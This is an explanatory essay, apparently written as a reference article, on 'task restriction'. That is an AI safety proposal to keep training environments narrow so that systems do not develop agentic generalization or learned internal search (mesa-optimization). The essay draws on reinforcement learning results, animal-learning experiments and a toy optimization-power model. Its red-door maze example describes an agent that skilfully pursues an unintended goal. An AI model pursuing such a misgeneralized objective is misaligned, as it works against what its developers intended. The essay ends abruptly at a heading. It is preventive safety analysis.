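# Limiting the Diversity of Training Environments to Restrain Agentic Generalization in AI

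## The proposal and the argument behind it

Task restriction is an AI safety proposal for preventing AI systems from becoming general-purpose agents. Developers would train each system on a few similar tasks in a few stable environments, and use it only in settings that resemble those environments. The system should become good at its job without becoming able to pursue goals in situations it was not trained for.

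Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the idea in one paragraph of a long theoretical paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The paper is about learned optimizers, or mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. Training is itself a search for internal settings that earn a good score, and they worried that it would sometimes produce a model that runs its own search, toward an objective that no programmer specified. Using a deliberately simple formal model, they argued that diverse environments make this more likely. If so, developers might make it less likely by keeping the training tasks highly restricted. To keep restricted systems useful, they suggested building many separate AI services that together cover what one general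 system could do. They presented all of this tentatively and described the conditions that produce learned optimizers as very poorly understood.

Their example of a maze with red doors shows why anyone would want the restriction. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever it reaches a door, and every door in training is red. Heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward, so training cannot determine which objective the agent acquires. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may steer skilfully to the red objects. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent's competence carries over to a new setting but the intended goal does not. An agent that had only memorized a sequence of turns would bump into walls instead. The case for task restriction depends on this clumsy failure usually being less dangerous than the skilful pursuit of the wrong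 goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists several related ways to reduce the risks of agency, including limiting a system's knowledge to one specialized domain and reducing the scope of its actions. Limiting actions stops a system from using an ability it has, whereas restricting its training tasks aims to prevent the ability from forming.

### Environments, policies and the stages of training

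Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system receives an observation, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. A complete run is called an episode. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the system to make actions that led to high reward more probable. The result is a policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy can also use earlier events in the episode, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this memory lets it adapt. For example, a walking robot with such a policy could detect that the floor is slippery and shorten its steps, with no further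 training.

An environment is everything the policy acts within: the rules, the observations, the available actions and the rewards. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, treat it as an executable set of rules,

$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y}).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible world states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions, and $T$ is the dynamics, or how each action changes the state. $\mathcal{O}$ contains the possible observations, $\Omega$ maps states to observations, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the feedback signals, such as rewards. An environment can hold many tasks, each consisting of a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. The task determines what earns a good score on a particular occasion, but the channel that carries the feedback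 is part of the environment.

Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI laboratories and at the startups that build environments for them. In one of their examples, a copy of Excel is the environment and making a table of revenue by region is a task, which an automatic grader checks by comparing the result with a reference solution. An environment like that might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one. Barber and Denain also warn that the industry uses "environment" and "task" loosely. A developer who reports training on a thousand environments may mean a thousand sets of rules or a thousand exercises, and the difference matters a lot for task restriction.

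Many current agents are language models, which learn in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model, either on chosen examples of good behaviour or by reinforcement learning in chosen environments, where the model attempts a task several times and a grader scores the attempts. A developer can therefore confine fine-tuning to a single environment even though the model's pretraining covered nearly every human activity that leaves a written record. Hubinger and colleagues referred simply to the tasks on which developers train AI systems. Much of the argument depends on whether the restriction must also apply to pretraining.

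### What counts as diversity

Environment diversity is how much training environments and tasks differ in the behaviour they call for, where behaviour means the rule that connects observations to actions. A rough test is to take the rule that earns the most reward in one environment, apply it unchanged in a second, and see how much less reward it earns than the best rule for that second environment. If it earns just as much, the two environments add no diversity, however different they look. The test is rough because training in one environment may not determine what the rule prescribes for observations that never occurred there.

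Self-driving cars, an example from Kirk and colleagues, show how many things can vary. A car may start on an unfamiliar street, which is a new instance of a familiar problem. The passenger may name another destination, which changes the goal and therefore what earns reward. An icy road changes the rules, because the same pressure on the brake has a different effect, while fog or darkness changes what the car observes. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "task generalisation" when only the reward function differs between training and testing, and "dynamics generalisation" when only the rules for how the environment changes are different. The available actions can vary too. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a version of WebShop, a simulated online shop that researchers use to train and test agents, in which the agent selects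 a product option with a ChooseOption command instead of a generic Click. The goods and the customer's wishes stay the same, but the agent has to learn new controls.

All these things can stay fixed for a whole episode, and some of them can also change while it runs. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) contrasts the load on a robot, which is constant, with the friction of the terrain, which changes as the robot drives. A policy can work out the load once, but it must keep adjusting to the friction. Simulated shops can differ in the same way. In WebShop, nothing happens until the agent acts. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) presents a simulated clothing store, built to evaluate and train agents, where customers order around the clock, suppliers change their prices or fail, and market shocks arrive with partial warning or none, over 30 to 45 simulated days or a full simulated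 year. A developer who only counted environments would count each shop as one, even though an agent needs far more flexibility to run the clothing store.

Zhang and colleagues also distinguish kinds of additional training by what the developer adds. Adding trajectories, which are records of attempts, gives the system more practice at the same tasks under the same rules. Adding tasks keeps the rules but brings new goals, constraints or starting situations. Only adding environments changes the rules, through different actions, dynamics, observations or feedback. Zhang and colleagues classify borderline methods by what each mainly delivers. A program that generates websites adds tasks if it guarantees only that the parts needed for particular exercises work. To add environments, it would have to deliver reusable worlds with their own interface or dynamics.

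Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction to support the opposite of task restriction. They argue that agents need training across many different sets of rules to cope with new worlds, and that developers should therefore build many worlds with different rules. They hold much the same view as Hubinger's group of what diversity does, but their recommendations conflict. The agreement is only suggestive, because Zhang and colleagues offer a position paper and Hubinger's group offers a toy model.

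The position paper also contains a measure of how far apart two environments are from the agent's point of view:

$$d_{\text{beh}}(E, E'; H, \Pi) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E),\; P(z_{1:H} \mid \pi, E')\big).$$

The term $z_{1:H}$ is the record of observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps, and $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. The distance between two environments is the largest difference that any policy in a chosen set $\Pi$ produces when run in both. If the distance is zero, no policy in the set could tell the environments apart, and they add no diversity. But the distance can be above zero even when the environments add no diversity, because an agent may easily tell them apart and still need the same behaviour in both. The distance therefore tends to overstate diversity in the sense used here.

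Harder tasks do not necessarily make training more diverse. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted the WebShop tasks into easy and hard ones according to how often a language model with 7 billion parameters solved them. Fine-tuning this model on the easy tasks alone raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100, while fine-tuning on the hard tasks themselves raised it to 81.4. By the rough test above, the hard tasks called for nearly the same behaviour as the easy ones and so added little diversity.

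A developer who wants to keep a system narrow still has to consider the difficulty of the training environment. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in three others. Agents tended to do better in unfamiliar environments when the states of their training environment contained more information and its tasks required longer, more intricate plans. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid, scored high on both properties and prepared agents better for a simulated science laboratory than a more realistic simulated household did. The correlation is based on only four environments, but it suggests that how well an agent trained in a single environment generalizes depends on which environment the developer chooses.

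### Agentic generalization as a matter of degree

Agentic generalization means pursuing goals competently in environments unlike those used in training. It requires more than accuracy on new inputs. An image classifier that correctly labels photographs it has never seen generalizes well, but it does not pursue an outcome or deal with the consequences of its own actions. A game-playing policy that handles new levels of the same game comes closer, but the rules and controls are the same as in training. Liu and colleagues give two examples that show how widely the degree of generalization can vary. An agent that has learned to shop on Amazon and then shops on eBay faces similar tasks, while an agent that moves from shopping to mathematical problem solving has to deal with different tools, states and goals.

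Researchers often report a generalization gap, which is the reward a policy earns in training situations minus the reward it earns in test situations. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy acting at random would have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly in both. A better measure of generalization compares a system's success in a held-out environment, one that the developers kept out of training, with its success there before that training.

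The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes four concepts of agent. A minimal agent is anything that does something, rather than having something happen to it, such as a beating heart. An intelligent agent, in the sense common in AI research, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. A rational agent, in the sense used in economics, makes choices consistent enough to look as if it is maximizing some quantity. An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

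Task restriction mostly concerns differences among agents of the intelligent kind. These range from reflex agents, which apply fixed responses to whatever they currently sense, to systems that learn from experience and plan ahead to reach a goal. Flexible goal-directed control, which means choosing different actions in different circumstances to reach the same outcome, increases along this range. The economists' concept of an agent provides a behavioural test of whether a system keeps steering toward the same outcome after its surroundings change. The argument doesn't rely on the intentional concept, so someone who doubts that machines have beliefs can still accept all of it.

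Agentic generalization also differs from learned optimization, although writers often treat them as the same. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings, so a bottle cap, which keeps water in without searching for anything, is not one. A model could search internally and still fail outside one board game, while a model that does no search could, at least in principle, handle many settings with a very large stock of learned responses. The 2019 argument is about search inside the model, but experiments on held-out environments measure behaviour, so their results support or undermine that argument only with a further assumption about the model's internal workings.

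### Four test cases

A thermostat in a changeable climate faces a wide range of temperatures. It switches the heating on and off to keep the room at one temperature, which barely satisfies the definition of flexible goal-directed control. But a single fixed rule, to heat whenever the room is colder than the setting, works all year, so the climate adds practically no diversity. The thermostat shows no agentic generalization, because if an electrician wired the switch backwards, it would keep applying its rule and freeze the house.

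Chess is harder to classify. Its rules, moves and goal never change, so a chess engine operates in one environment, but that environment contains more positions than any player could memorize. The rough test gives two answers, because moves memorized for one position are useless in another, but the rule "look ahead and choose the line that turns out best" works in all of them. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their notion of an environment's separate instances is vague for this reason, since an environment can be divided at several levels. They note that the best chess, Go and shogi programs of the time relied on search written by programmers, and think it plausible that a system trained to play chess well without such help would have to learn to search internally. If so, a system can learn to search in one environment with one set of rules. It would still have little agentic generalization,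 because it could only play chess. To prevent learned search itself, a developer would have to restrict the variety of instances as well as the number of rule sets.

If a maze solver's training mazes share one layout and differ only in wall colour, the same turns solve all of them, so diversity is zero. The distance defined by Zhang and colleagues is still positive for any agent that can see colour. Variation that requires no new behaviour can also affect how a policy generalizes. In the red-door example, if the doors had been many colours, an agent that seeks doors would have earned a different reward from one that seeks red things. Liu and colleagues found that adding small amounts of irrelevant content to agents' observations during training, without changing the tasks, improved their performance in environments they had not trained in. A developer practising task restriction therefore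 has to track such variation separately from diversity.

In the last case, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned two language models in a single web shop environment, WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.6 to 86.5 in WebShop and by an average of 4.8 points in four other environments (a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world). The 3-billion-parameter model gained 72.6 points in WebShop and an average of 6.3 elsewhere. The contrast was clearest in the household, where the larger model scored 24.1 after training in WebShop and 92.0 after training in the household itself. The shop and the household require very different things, and fine-tuning in the shop mostly improved performance in the shop.

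This result seems to support task restriction, but the larger model already scored 67.0 in the grid world and about 30 in the other environments before this fine-tuning. Whatever ability to act in varied settings those scores reflect did not come from training on the web shop. Narrow fine-tuning left most of that ability in place and increased it in some environments. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and the result may not hold for large ones.

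### The six premises

The argument for task restriction has six premises. Its conclusion is that developers can prevent dangerous agentic generalization by keeping training environments few and stable, and that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks. Premises 1 and 2 concern whether the restriction would have its intended effect, and premise 3 concerns whether developers could carry it out. Premise 4 concerns whether it would improve safety on balance. Premises 5 and 6 concern usefulness and adoption.

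1. *Flexible goal-directed control pays only where environments vary.* Where one stored response always works, the machinery for working out a new response costs something and earns nothing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's thesis that cognition serves to deal with environmental complexity makes a related claim about animals. For AI, the researcher Richard Ngo puts the point plainly in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), a podcast interview: a system in a narrow domain can memorize a collection of heuristics, while a wide range of environments demands more than memory. But Ngo mentions long time horizons and scarce data alongside the range of environments, and a single unvarying environment can have either. The weak word in the premise is "only".

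2. *Training that does not reward flexible control will not produce it.* Premise 1 is about what pays, and this one is about what training turns up, which can be more than what pays. Hubinger and colleagues supply the awkward case themselves. Imagine a training process that favours short programs and has a single long, complicated maze to solve. Listing every turn takes a long program, whereas a general method for finding a path through any maze is fairly short. The process might then produce a solver for all mazes from an environment that contains one. Nothing rewarded the generality, which came along with the brevity. How often real training behaves like this is an empirical question.

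3. *Developers can make a capable system narrow and keep it narrow.* They might train a system from the beginning on a narrow diet of tasks, or they might take a broadly pretrained model and confine it or remove abilities from it. The web-shop results bear on the choice, because they show general ability surviving a narrow final stage. Keeping a system narrow is a further demand, since a user or another company may train it again.

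4. *Narrowness does not bring safety failures as bad as those it prevents.* Use seldom matches training exactly, and researchers call the mismatch distribution shift. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers of self-driving cars may be able to train only in certain cities or certain weather and yet need the car to cope elsewhere. A narrow policy that meets its first icy road may fail in a simple way and still kill someone. There is also the maze with red doors, where too little variation in training was what left the agent's goal undetermined. A defender of the proposal can answer that operators should keep the conditions of use stable as well, which makes the premise easier to believe and narrows the range of jobs the system can take.

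5. *Narrow systems can do enough of the useful work.* Hubinger and colleagues rely here on an idea that Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, developed under the name comprehensive AI services. The forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Even Zhang and colleagues largely agree that specialized agents can suffice where the setting is fixed, and confine their own claim to agents that must adapt when the rules change. The dispute is over how much valuable work has that fixed character, and whether a large collection of services, once people connect them, remains a collection of narrow systems.

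6. *Developers will accept the limits.* Someone has to forgo the abilities that broad training would bring. Barber and Denain report that creating diverse, high-quality environments and tasks has become a key bottleneck for developers who want more capable models, so the current incentive runs toward supplying more of them. The premise also has to hold for competitors and customers, since one cautious company's restraint does little for safety if its rivals train general agents and its customers switch to them.

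## When variable environments favour flexible behaviour in animals

Biologists and philosophers developed a version of premise 1 well before anyone applied it to AI. They were trying to explain why some animals adjust their behaviour to their circumstances while others rely on fixed responses, and most of their explanations involve how much the environment varies. Their theories and experiments support much of the premise, but not its strictest reading, that flexible behaviour is never advantageous when the right response stays the same.

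### The environmental complexity thesis

In *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*, Godfrey-Smith proposes that the function of cognition "is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." Seth explains the terms in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*. The function of something is the effect that accounts for its existence, usually through natural selection. Complexity means variety, so an environment is complex if it has many different states. Cognition covers perception, memory, internal representation and decision making, although Seth complains that Godfrey-Smith uses the word in several senses.

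According to the thesis, environmental complexity is necessary for cognition but not sufficient. Godfrey-Smith adds that something important to the organism must vary, and that it must have a stable relationship with something the organism can observe. If predators come and go, for example, an animal that hides only when one is near can spend the rest of its time feeding. If predators were always near, it could simply stay hidden. The animal also needs a sound or smell that reliably accompanies predators, because otherwise it could not tell when to hide.

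In Seth's version, complex behaviour, or a complex mechanism behind it, can be understood as a way of responding well to environmental variability. He separates behaviour from mechanism because a simple mechanism can produce complicated behaviour. He illustrates this with Herbert Simon's imaginary ant, which crosses a beach by turning right when a clump of sand is on its left and left when one is on its right. An observer who could not see the clumps would find the ant's path bafflingly complex. AI researchers can similarly mistake an agent's impressive behaviour in a single environment for evidence of a complex mechanism.

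Seth also draws on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. If an agent responds to every disturbance in the same way, its outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do. To hold an outcome such as body temperature steady, the agent has to match varied disturbances with varied responses, which is nearly the definition of flexible goal-directed control. The law implies that one response is enough where the disturbances never vary, but an agent in such a place could still have more.

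Some of Seth's simulations show that the kind of variability affects what evolves. In one study, he evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to find their way home. Controllers with reliable sensors came to use only one kind of sensory information, while those with noisy sensors combined several. In another, he evolved strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Random noise in some parts of the simulation led to strategies with more memory, but noise in other parts did not. The amount of variation in an environment is therefore a poor guide to how much flexibility it will produce, unless one also knows whether the variation gives the agent something useful to respond to.

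Evidence from living organisms is harder to interpret. In *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition*, Lyon examines the proteins that bacteria use to detect conditions and trigger responses. Microbiologists take a genome that encodes more of these proteins as a sign that the bacterium lives in a more complex environment, which fits the thesis. But Lyon warns that the number of proteins does not always reliably indicate complex behaviour. A correlation across species also cannot show what would happen to one population if its environment stayed constant.

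### When learning pays

Plasticity is an organism's capacity to change its behaviour or form in response to its circumstances. Learning is an unusually general kind of plasticity. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, contrasts it with the way many birds begin courtship when the days lengthen. Natural selection built that courtship response over many generations, and it works for one cue and one set of behaviours. A bird that learns to press a lever for food develops a useful response to something its ancestors never met. Agentic generalization in AI is more like learning than like the courtship response.

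According to *On the Evolution of Learning*, the biologist David Stephens concluded in 1991 that learning is valuable when conditions change between generations but stay regular within each one. Suppose, for example, that an animal chooses between two foods 20 times in its life, and only one of the foods is nourishing. An animal that learns picks at random the first time, discovers which food is good and sticks to it, so it averages 19.5 good meals.

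Learning gives an animal no advantage when its environment is completely constant or completely unpredictable. If the same food is nourishing in every generation, an animal with an inherited preference for it gets 20 good meals and does better than one that has to learn, even ignoring the biological burden of being able to learn. If the nourishing food changes at random between generations but not within them, a fixed preference yields only 10 good meals on average, and learning is far better. If it changes at random before every meal, both animals average 10 good meals, and the one that learns carries the burden of an ability it cannot use.

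### Selection experiments on fruit flies

Fruit flies can produce a new generation in two weeks, so researchers can impose a pattern of environmental change and see what evolves. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separated two easily confused aspects of change. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in her doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, describes them as the reliability of experience and the fixity of the best action. Reliability is how well a fly's past experience indicates what it should do now, and fixity is how far the same action remains the best one. Over 30 generations, learning evolved under some combinations of the two and non-learning under others, because the effect of a fixed best action depended on how informative experience was.

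A second experiment suggests that selection can produce quite specific learning abilities. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) independently varied how reliable smells and colours were as guides for flies. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and the reverse held where colours had been reliable. This is encouraging for task restriction because a restricted environment produced a restricted ability.

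Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, came closer to testing premise 1 directly, because they rewarded the same choice in every generation. They let flies choose between laying eggs on orange-juice jelly and pineapple-juice jelly. For some populations they bred the next generation only from eggs on orange, and for others only from eggs on pineapple. In half of the selected populations, flies also had a chance to learn, because they first met the wrong jelly laced with bitter quinine. Three to six hours later they chose between fresh jellies without quinine, and the next generation was bred from eggs laid during this second choice. A fly could therefore choose correctly because it had inherited the right preference or because it remembered the bitter taste.

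The experiment ran for 47 generations, with a few interruptions, and an accidental insecticide poisoning wiped out 14 of the 39 populations. The populations with a chance to learn evolved better learning, even though the right choice had never changed. Mery and Kawecki had predicted this from a 1994 model by Papaj, in which selection favours learning as long as the inherited response falls short of the best one, because learning makes up the difference. Under this model, learning should lose its advantage once the inherited response is nearly perfect, so the result need not contradict Stephens's conclusion about environments that have been constant for a very long time.

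The opportunity to learn also affected how the inborn preference evolved. Populations selected for pineapple evolved a stronger inborn preference when they could learn, whereas in populations selected for orange, the opportunity to learn reduced the change in inborn preference. Learning can apparently either speed up or slow down the evolution of a fixed response that would make learning unnecessary.

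In an earlier experiment described in Kawecki's review, the two researchers switched the correct jelly between generations, so only flies with a good memory could choose well each time. The starting population had shown no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations learned robustly. They still avoided the formerly bitter jelly after three hours, while unselected flies had lost most of their response after one.

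The researchers then gave these flies a very different test, in which an airborne smell accompanied violent shaking. The selected flies again learned much better than the unselected ones, although the test involved no egg-laying, fruit juice or bitter taste. They also remembered better after 24 hours, although selection had only required them to remember for about six. Selection on one narrow task had improved a more general ability than the task required, although the generalization was limited, since both tests involved connecting a smell with something unpleasant. This bears on premise 2, that training will not produce flexible control that it does not reward.

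### The price of being able to learn

Stephens's conclusion about constant environments is stronger if the ability to learn reduces an animal's fitness even when the animal does not use it. This was true of the selected flies. Kawecki reports that they lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae, long before they had any eggs to lay. Conversely, populations that researchers had selected for tolerance of poor larval food or for slower ageing became worse at learning. Brains in general also use a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest.

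Flexible behaviour does not always have large drawbacks, however. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps that became fast learners within 10 generations of artificial selection. It compares them with unselected wasps on lifespan, fat reserves, body size and eggs, and reports only modest trade-offs. Earlier work on the same wasps had found no difference in brain size. When the drawbacks of flexibility are this small, selection in a stable environment acts only weakly against it, and it may persist for a long time without being useful.

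### When using a cue beats a fixed response

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled an earlier step in evolution, when an animal first begins to act on information. In their example, one kind of jellyfish swims briskly all the time, which protects it from predators but wastes energy when none are near. Another kind has touch receptors and flees only when it senses a strong enough stimulus. This saves energy, but the jellyfish sometimes misses a predator and sometimes flees when there is none. The model leaves out learning within a lifetime, so flexibility here means responding differently to different cues.

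The strength of the cue varies randomly around 0 when no predator is present and around $y$ when one is, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The jellyfish that uses the cue does better than the one that always flees when

$$\gamma\,\Phi\!\left(x+\frac{y}{2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(x-\frac{y}{2}\right)>\kappa y.$$

Here $y$ measures how well the sensor distinguishes danger from safety. The bias $x$ is how far the animal's threshold for fleeing lies above the midpoint between the two average cue strengths, so an animal with a negative $x$ flees on weak evidence. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The first $\Phi$ term is the chance of staying put when there is no predator, and the second is the chance of missing a predator that is there. $\kappa$ is the penalty for maintaining each unit of discrimination, relative to the penalty for missing predators.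 Sensors can use a lot of energy. A blowfly's retina, for example, uses 8 percent of the fly's energy.

The remaining symbol compares the costs of the two errors:

$$\gamma=\frac{(v_c-v_f)(1-p)}{(v_h-v_m)\,p}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a predator is present. The payoffs are $v_h$ for fleeing from a real predator, $v_m$ for missing one, $v_c$ for staying put when it is safe, and $v_f$ for fleeing from nothing. The numerator is what an animal that always flees loses through needless escapes, and the denominator is what an animal that never flees loses to predators. Turner and colleagues assume that the denominator is larger, which keeps $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

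They call $\gamma$ environmental complexity, but it measures how similar the losses from the two errors are, not the number of environments. The model has only two states however large $\gamma$ is. Adding a hundred training environments to an AI system's curriculum would not necessarily change anything that corresponds to $\gamma$. The model contains premise 1 as a special case. If predators are always present, $p$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0, so the left side of the inequality is negative and no sensor is worth having.

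Between that extreme and perfect balance, the result depends on the details. Take a cost of $\kappa=0.1$ and an unbiased animal ($x=0$) with a fairly poor sensor ($y=1$), which makes each kind of error 31 percent of the time. It beats the fixed response only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.59. At $\gamma=0.5$ it fails, but some other combinations succeed:

| Sensor $y$ | Bias $x$ | Left side | Cost $\kappa y$ | Better strategy |
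|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.1 | always flee |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.091 | 0.1 | always flee |
| 2 | 0 | 0.262 | 0.2 | use the cue |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.279 | 0.2 | use the cue |

Most of the improvement in this example comes from the better sensor, and a bias towards fleeing adds a little more. With both, the animal still has false alarms 31 percent of the time but misses only 7 percent of predators. As $\gamma$ falls, fewer combinations of sensor and bias work, and below about 0.37 none do at this cost. Greater regularity therefore makes flexible behaviour harder to evolve well before making it impossible. A mutant that uses information for the first time will probably have a poor sensor and an arbitrary bias, so a population may take a long time to produce one of the few combinations that work.

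In a population that already uses information, a move to a more regular environment can eliminate flexible behaviour or strengthen it, depending on how well developed it was when the change came. In an example from Turner and colleagues, predators become deadlier and $\gamma$ drops from 0.86 to 0.43. With their payoffs, an unbiased animal with a very weak sensor ($y=0.5$) would beat the fixed response before the change and lose to it afterwards, while one with a good sensor ($y=3$) would beat it comfortably both times. Selection may then improve the good sensor further, because errors now do more harm overall.

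### What carries over to machine training

Stephens's result is the part of premise 1 that transfers best to reinforcement learning. It has a fairly close counterpart there, with an episode in place of a lifetime and training in place of evolution. A policy with memory benefits from adapting during an episode when conditions differ between episodes but remain regular within each one. The load on a robot can vary in this way. If the load is the same in every episode, training can build the right response into the policy, which then gains nothing by working out the load each time.

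The drawbacks of plasticity carry over to AI much less well. A fly that learns better may live a shorter life, and a jellyfish must spend energy maintaining its receptors whether or not a predator comes. A neural network of a fixed size generally needs the same computation to run whether its connections support one narrow skill or several general ones, so keeping an unused ability may take no extra computation. Some training methods penalize large weights or limit a model's size, but this pressure need not work against flexibility. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, the general method was shorter than a list of turns. The drawback in their formal model of learned optimization is a different one, the share of the training process's effort that goes into building a search procedure. If flexible control needs no upkeep, the biological argument gives a reason for it not to arise in a constant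 environment, but little reason for it to disappear once it has arisen.

This is why the starting point matters. Animals in dark caves have lost their sight, but the loss took many generations and happened under pressure to save energy. Turner and colleagues' example suggests that even under such pressure, a well-developed ability can survive a move to a more regular environment. A pretrained language model already has broad abilities when fine-tuning begins, so it is more like the jellyfish with a good sensor than the first mutant. The evolutionary case for task restriction is therefore strongest for systems that developers train from scratch.

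Developers also choose the environment, the reward and the length of training, and they can test for unwanted abilities along the way. No one had that control over natural evolution, so the fruit-fly experiments, where researchers chose the conditions, are a better guide than the history of wild species. In Mery and Kawecki's experiment the right choice never changed, yet learning improved, because each fly received a useful warning early in life and the inherited preference was still imperfect. A developer who keeps the correct behaviour constant but leaves informative feedback inside each episode could get the same result. To avoid it, the developer might have to remove the feedback as well, or train until the fixed response is so good that adapting adds nothing.

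## Why varied training tasks favour learned search

Most of the work of producing flexible behaviour in a neural network happens during training. Hubinger and colleagues asked how much of that work would go into perfecting fixed responses and how much into building a system that works out responses for itself. In their model, the split depends on how many different situations the system has to handle.

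### Two places to do the work

Hubinger and colleagues measure effort as optimization power, in bits. One bit halves a set of candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidate policies down to one. Guaranteeing a given level of performance means ruling out enough bad policies, which takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the system's fixed responses, or the trained system can supply them while it runs, by searching through possible actions for the situation it is in. For tic-tac-toe, a few simple rules give perfect play, so the system doesn't need a search procedure.

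Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment contains $N$ instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. To build a system that adds $x$ bits of search in each instance, training must spend $f(x)$ bits. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning. Tuning for one instance does nothing for the others, so training has to split these bits $N$ ways. The search procedure works on whichever instance the system is facing, so every instance gets the full $x$ bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the amount of search that gives each instance the most optimization overall:

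$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P.$$

If each extra bit of search takes more training effort than the last, the maximum lies where $f'(x^*) = N$, unless the budget runs out first. Another bit of search is worth building as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training effort, because $N$ bits of tuning spread over $N$ instances give each instance only one bit. Adding instances therefore raises the amount of training effort that an extra bit of search can justify. This is the theoretical case for premise 1, that flexible control is worthwhile only where environments vary.

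Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that $f$ does not depend on $N$. They defend this assumption by arguing that a search procedure looks much the same in any environment, but admit that this is only roughly true. The model also treats a bit of tuning and a bit of search as equally useful, and does not limit search at run time, although real systems have limited computing power.

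The assumption that instances have nothing in common is harder to accept. In Xi and colleagues' web shop, for example, training on easy tasks carried over to hard ones. Where this happens, $N$ is better understood as the number of distinct policies the tasks require, so adding a thousand similar tasks barely changes it.

### A worked example

Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers, so this example uses the invented values $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 5x^2$. Then $f'(x) = 10x$, and the best amount of search is $x^* = N/10$. The budget caps $x$ at about 14.1, where $5x^2$ reaches 1000.

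| Instances $N$ | Best $x$ (bits of search) | Bits of tuning per instance | Share supplied by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 999.95 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 | 99.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the change happens between 10 and 100 instances, and above about 141 instances the whole budget goes into search. The single-instance system gets far more optimization for its one job, about 1,000 bits compared with 14 for the system that handles 1,000 instances. To get that advantage on every instance, a developer would have to replace the general system with 1,000 narrow ones, which would need 1,000 training budgets.

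If search is a hundred times easier to acquire, with $f(x) = 0.05x^2$, the best $x$ becomes $10N$. Search then supplies 67 percent of the optimization at $N = 10$ and all of it beyond about 14 instances. At $N = 1$ its share is still only about 1 percent, so restriction still works, but the developer has much less room for variety. A pretrained language model may be in this position if it has already learned most of what planning requires.

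A larger training budget has the opposite effect. Unless the budget is small enough to limit $x$, $P$ does not affect the best $x$. With the original $f(x)$ and 100 instances, raising $P$ from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves search at 10 bits but raises tuning from 5 bits to 95, so search's share falls to about 10 percent. More training in a fixed environment therefore makes the system rely more on stored responses. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggested in 2019 that training would do most of the optimizing in many systems of the time, because developers used far more computation to train them than to run them.

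The shape of $f$ matters too. In the table, even the single-instance system does a little search, because a little search takes very few bits. But a real search procedure may do nothing useful until most of its parts are in place. Suppose that any search requires an initial 400 bits, on top of the $5x^2$. Then training builds no search until there are about 89 instances, at which point the best $x$ jumps from zero to almost 9 bits, or 80 percent of the total. This threshold makes task restriction more effective, because a sufficiently narrow environment produces no search. However, a developer who gradually added variety would get little warning before the jump.

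### One long maze

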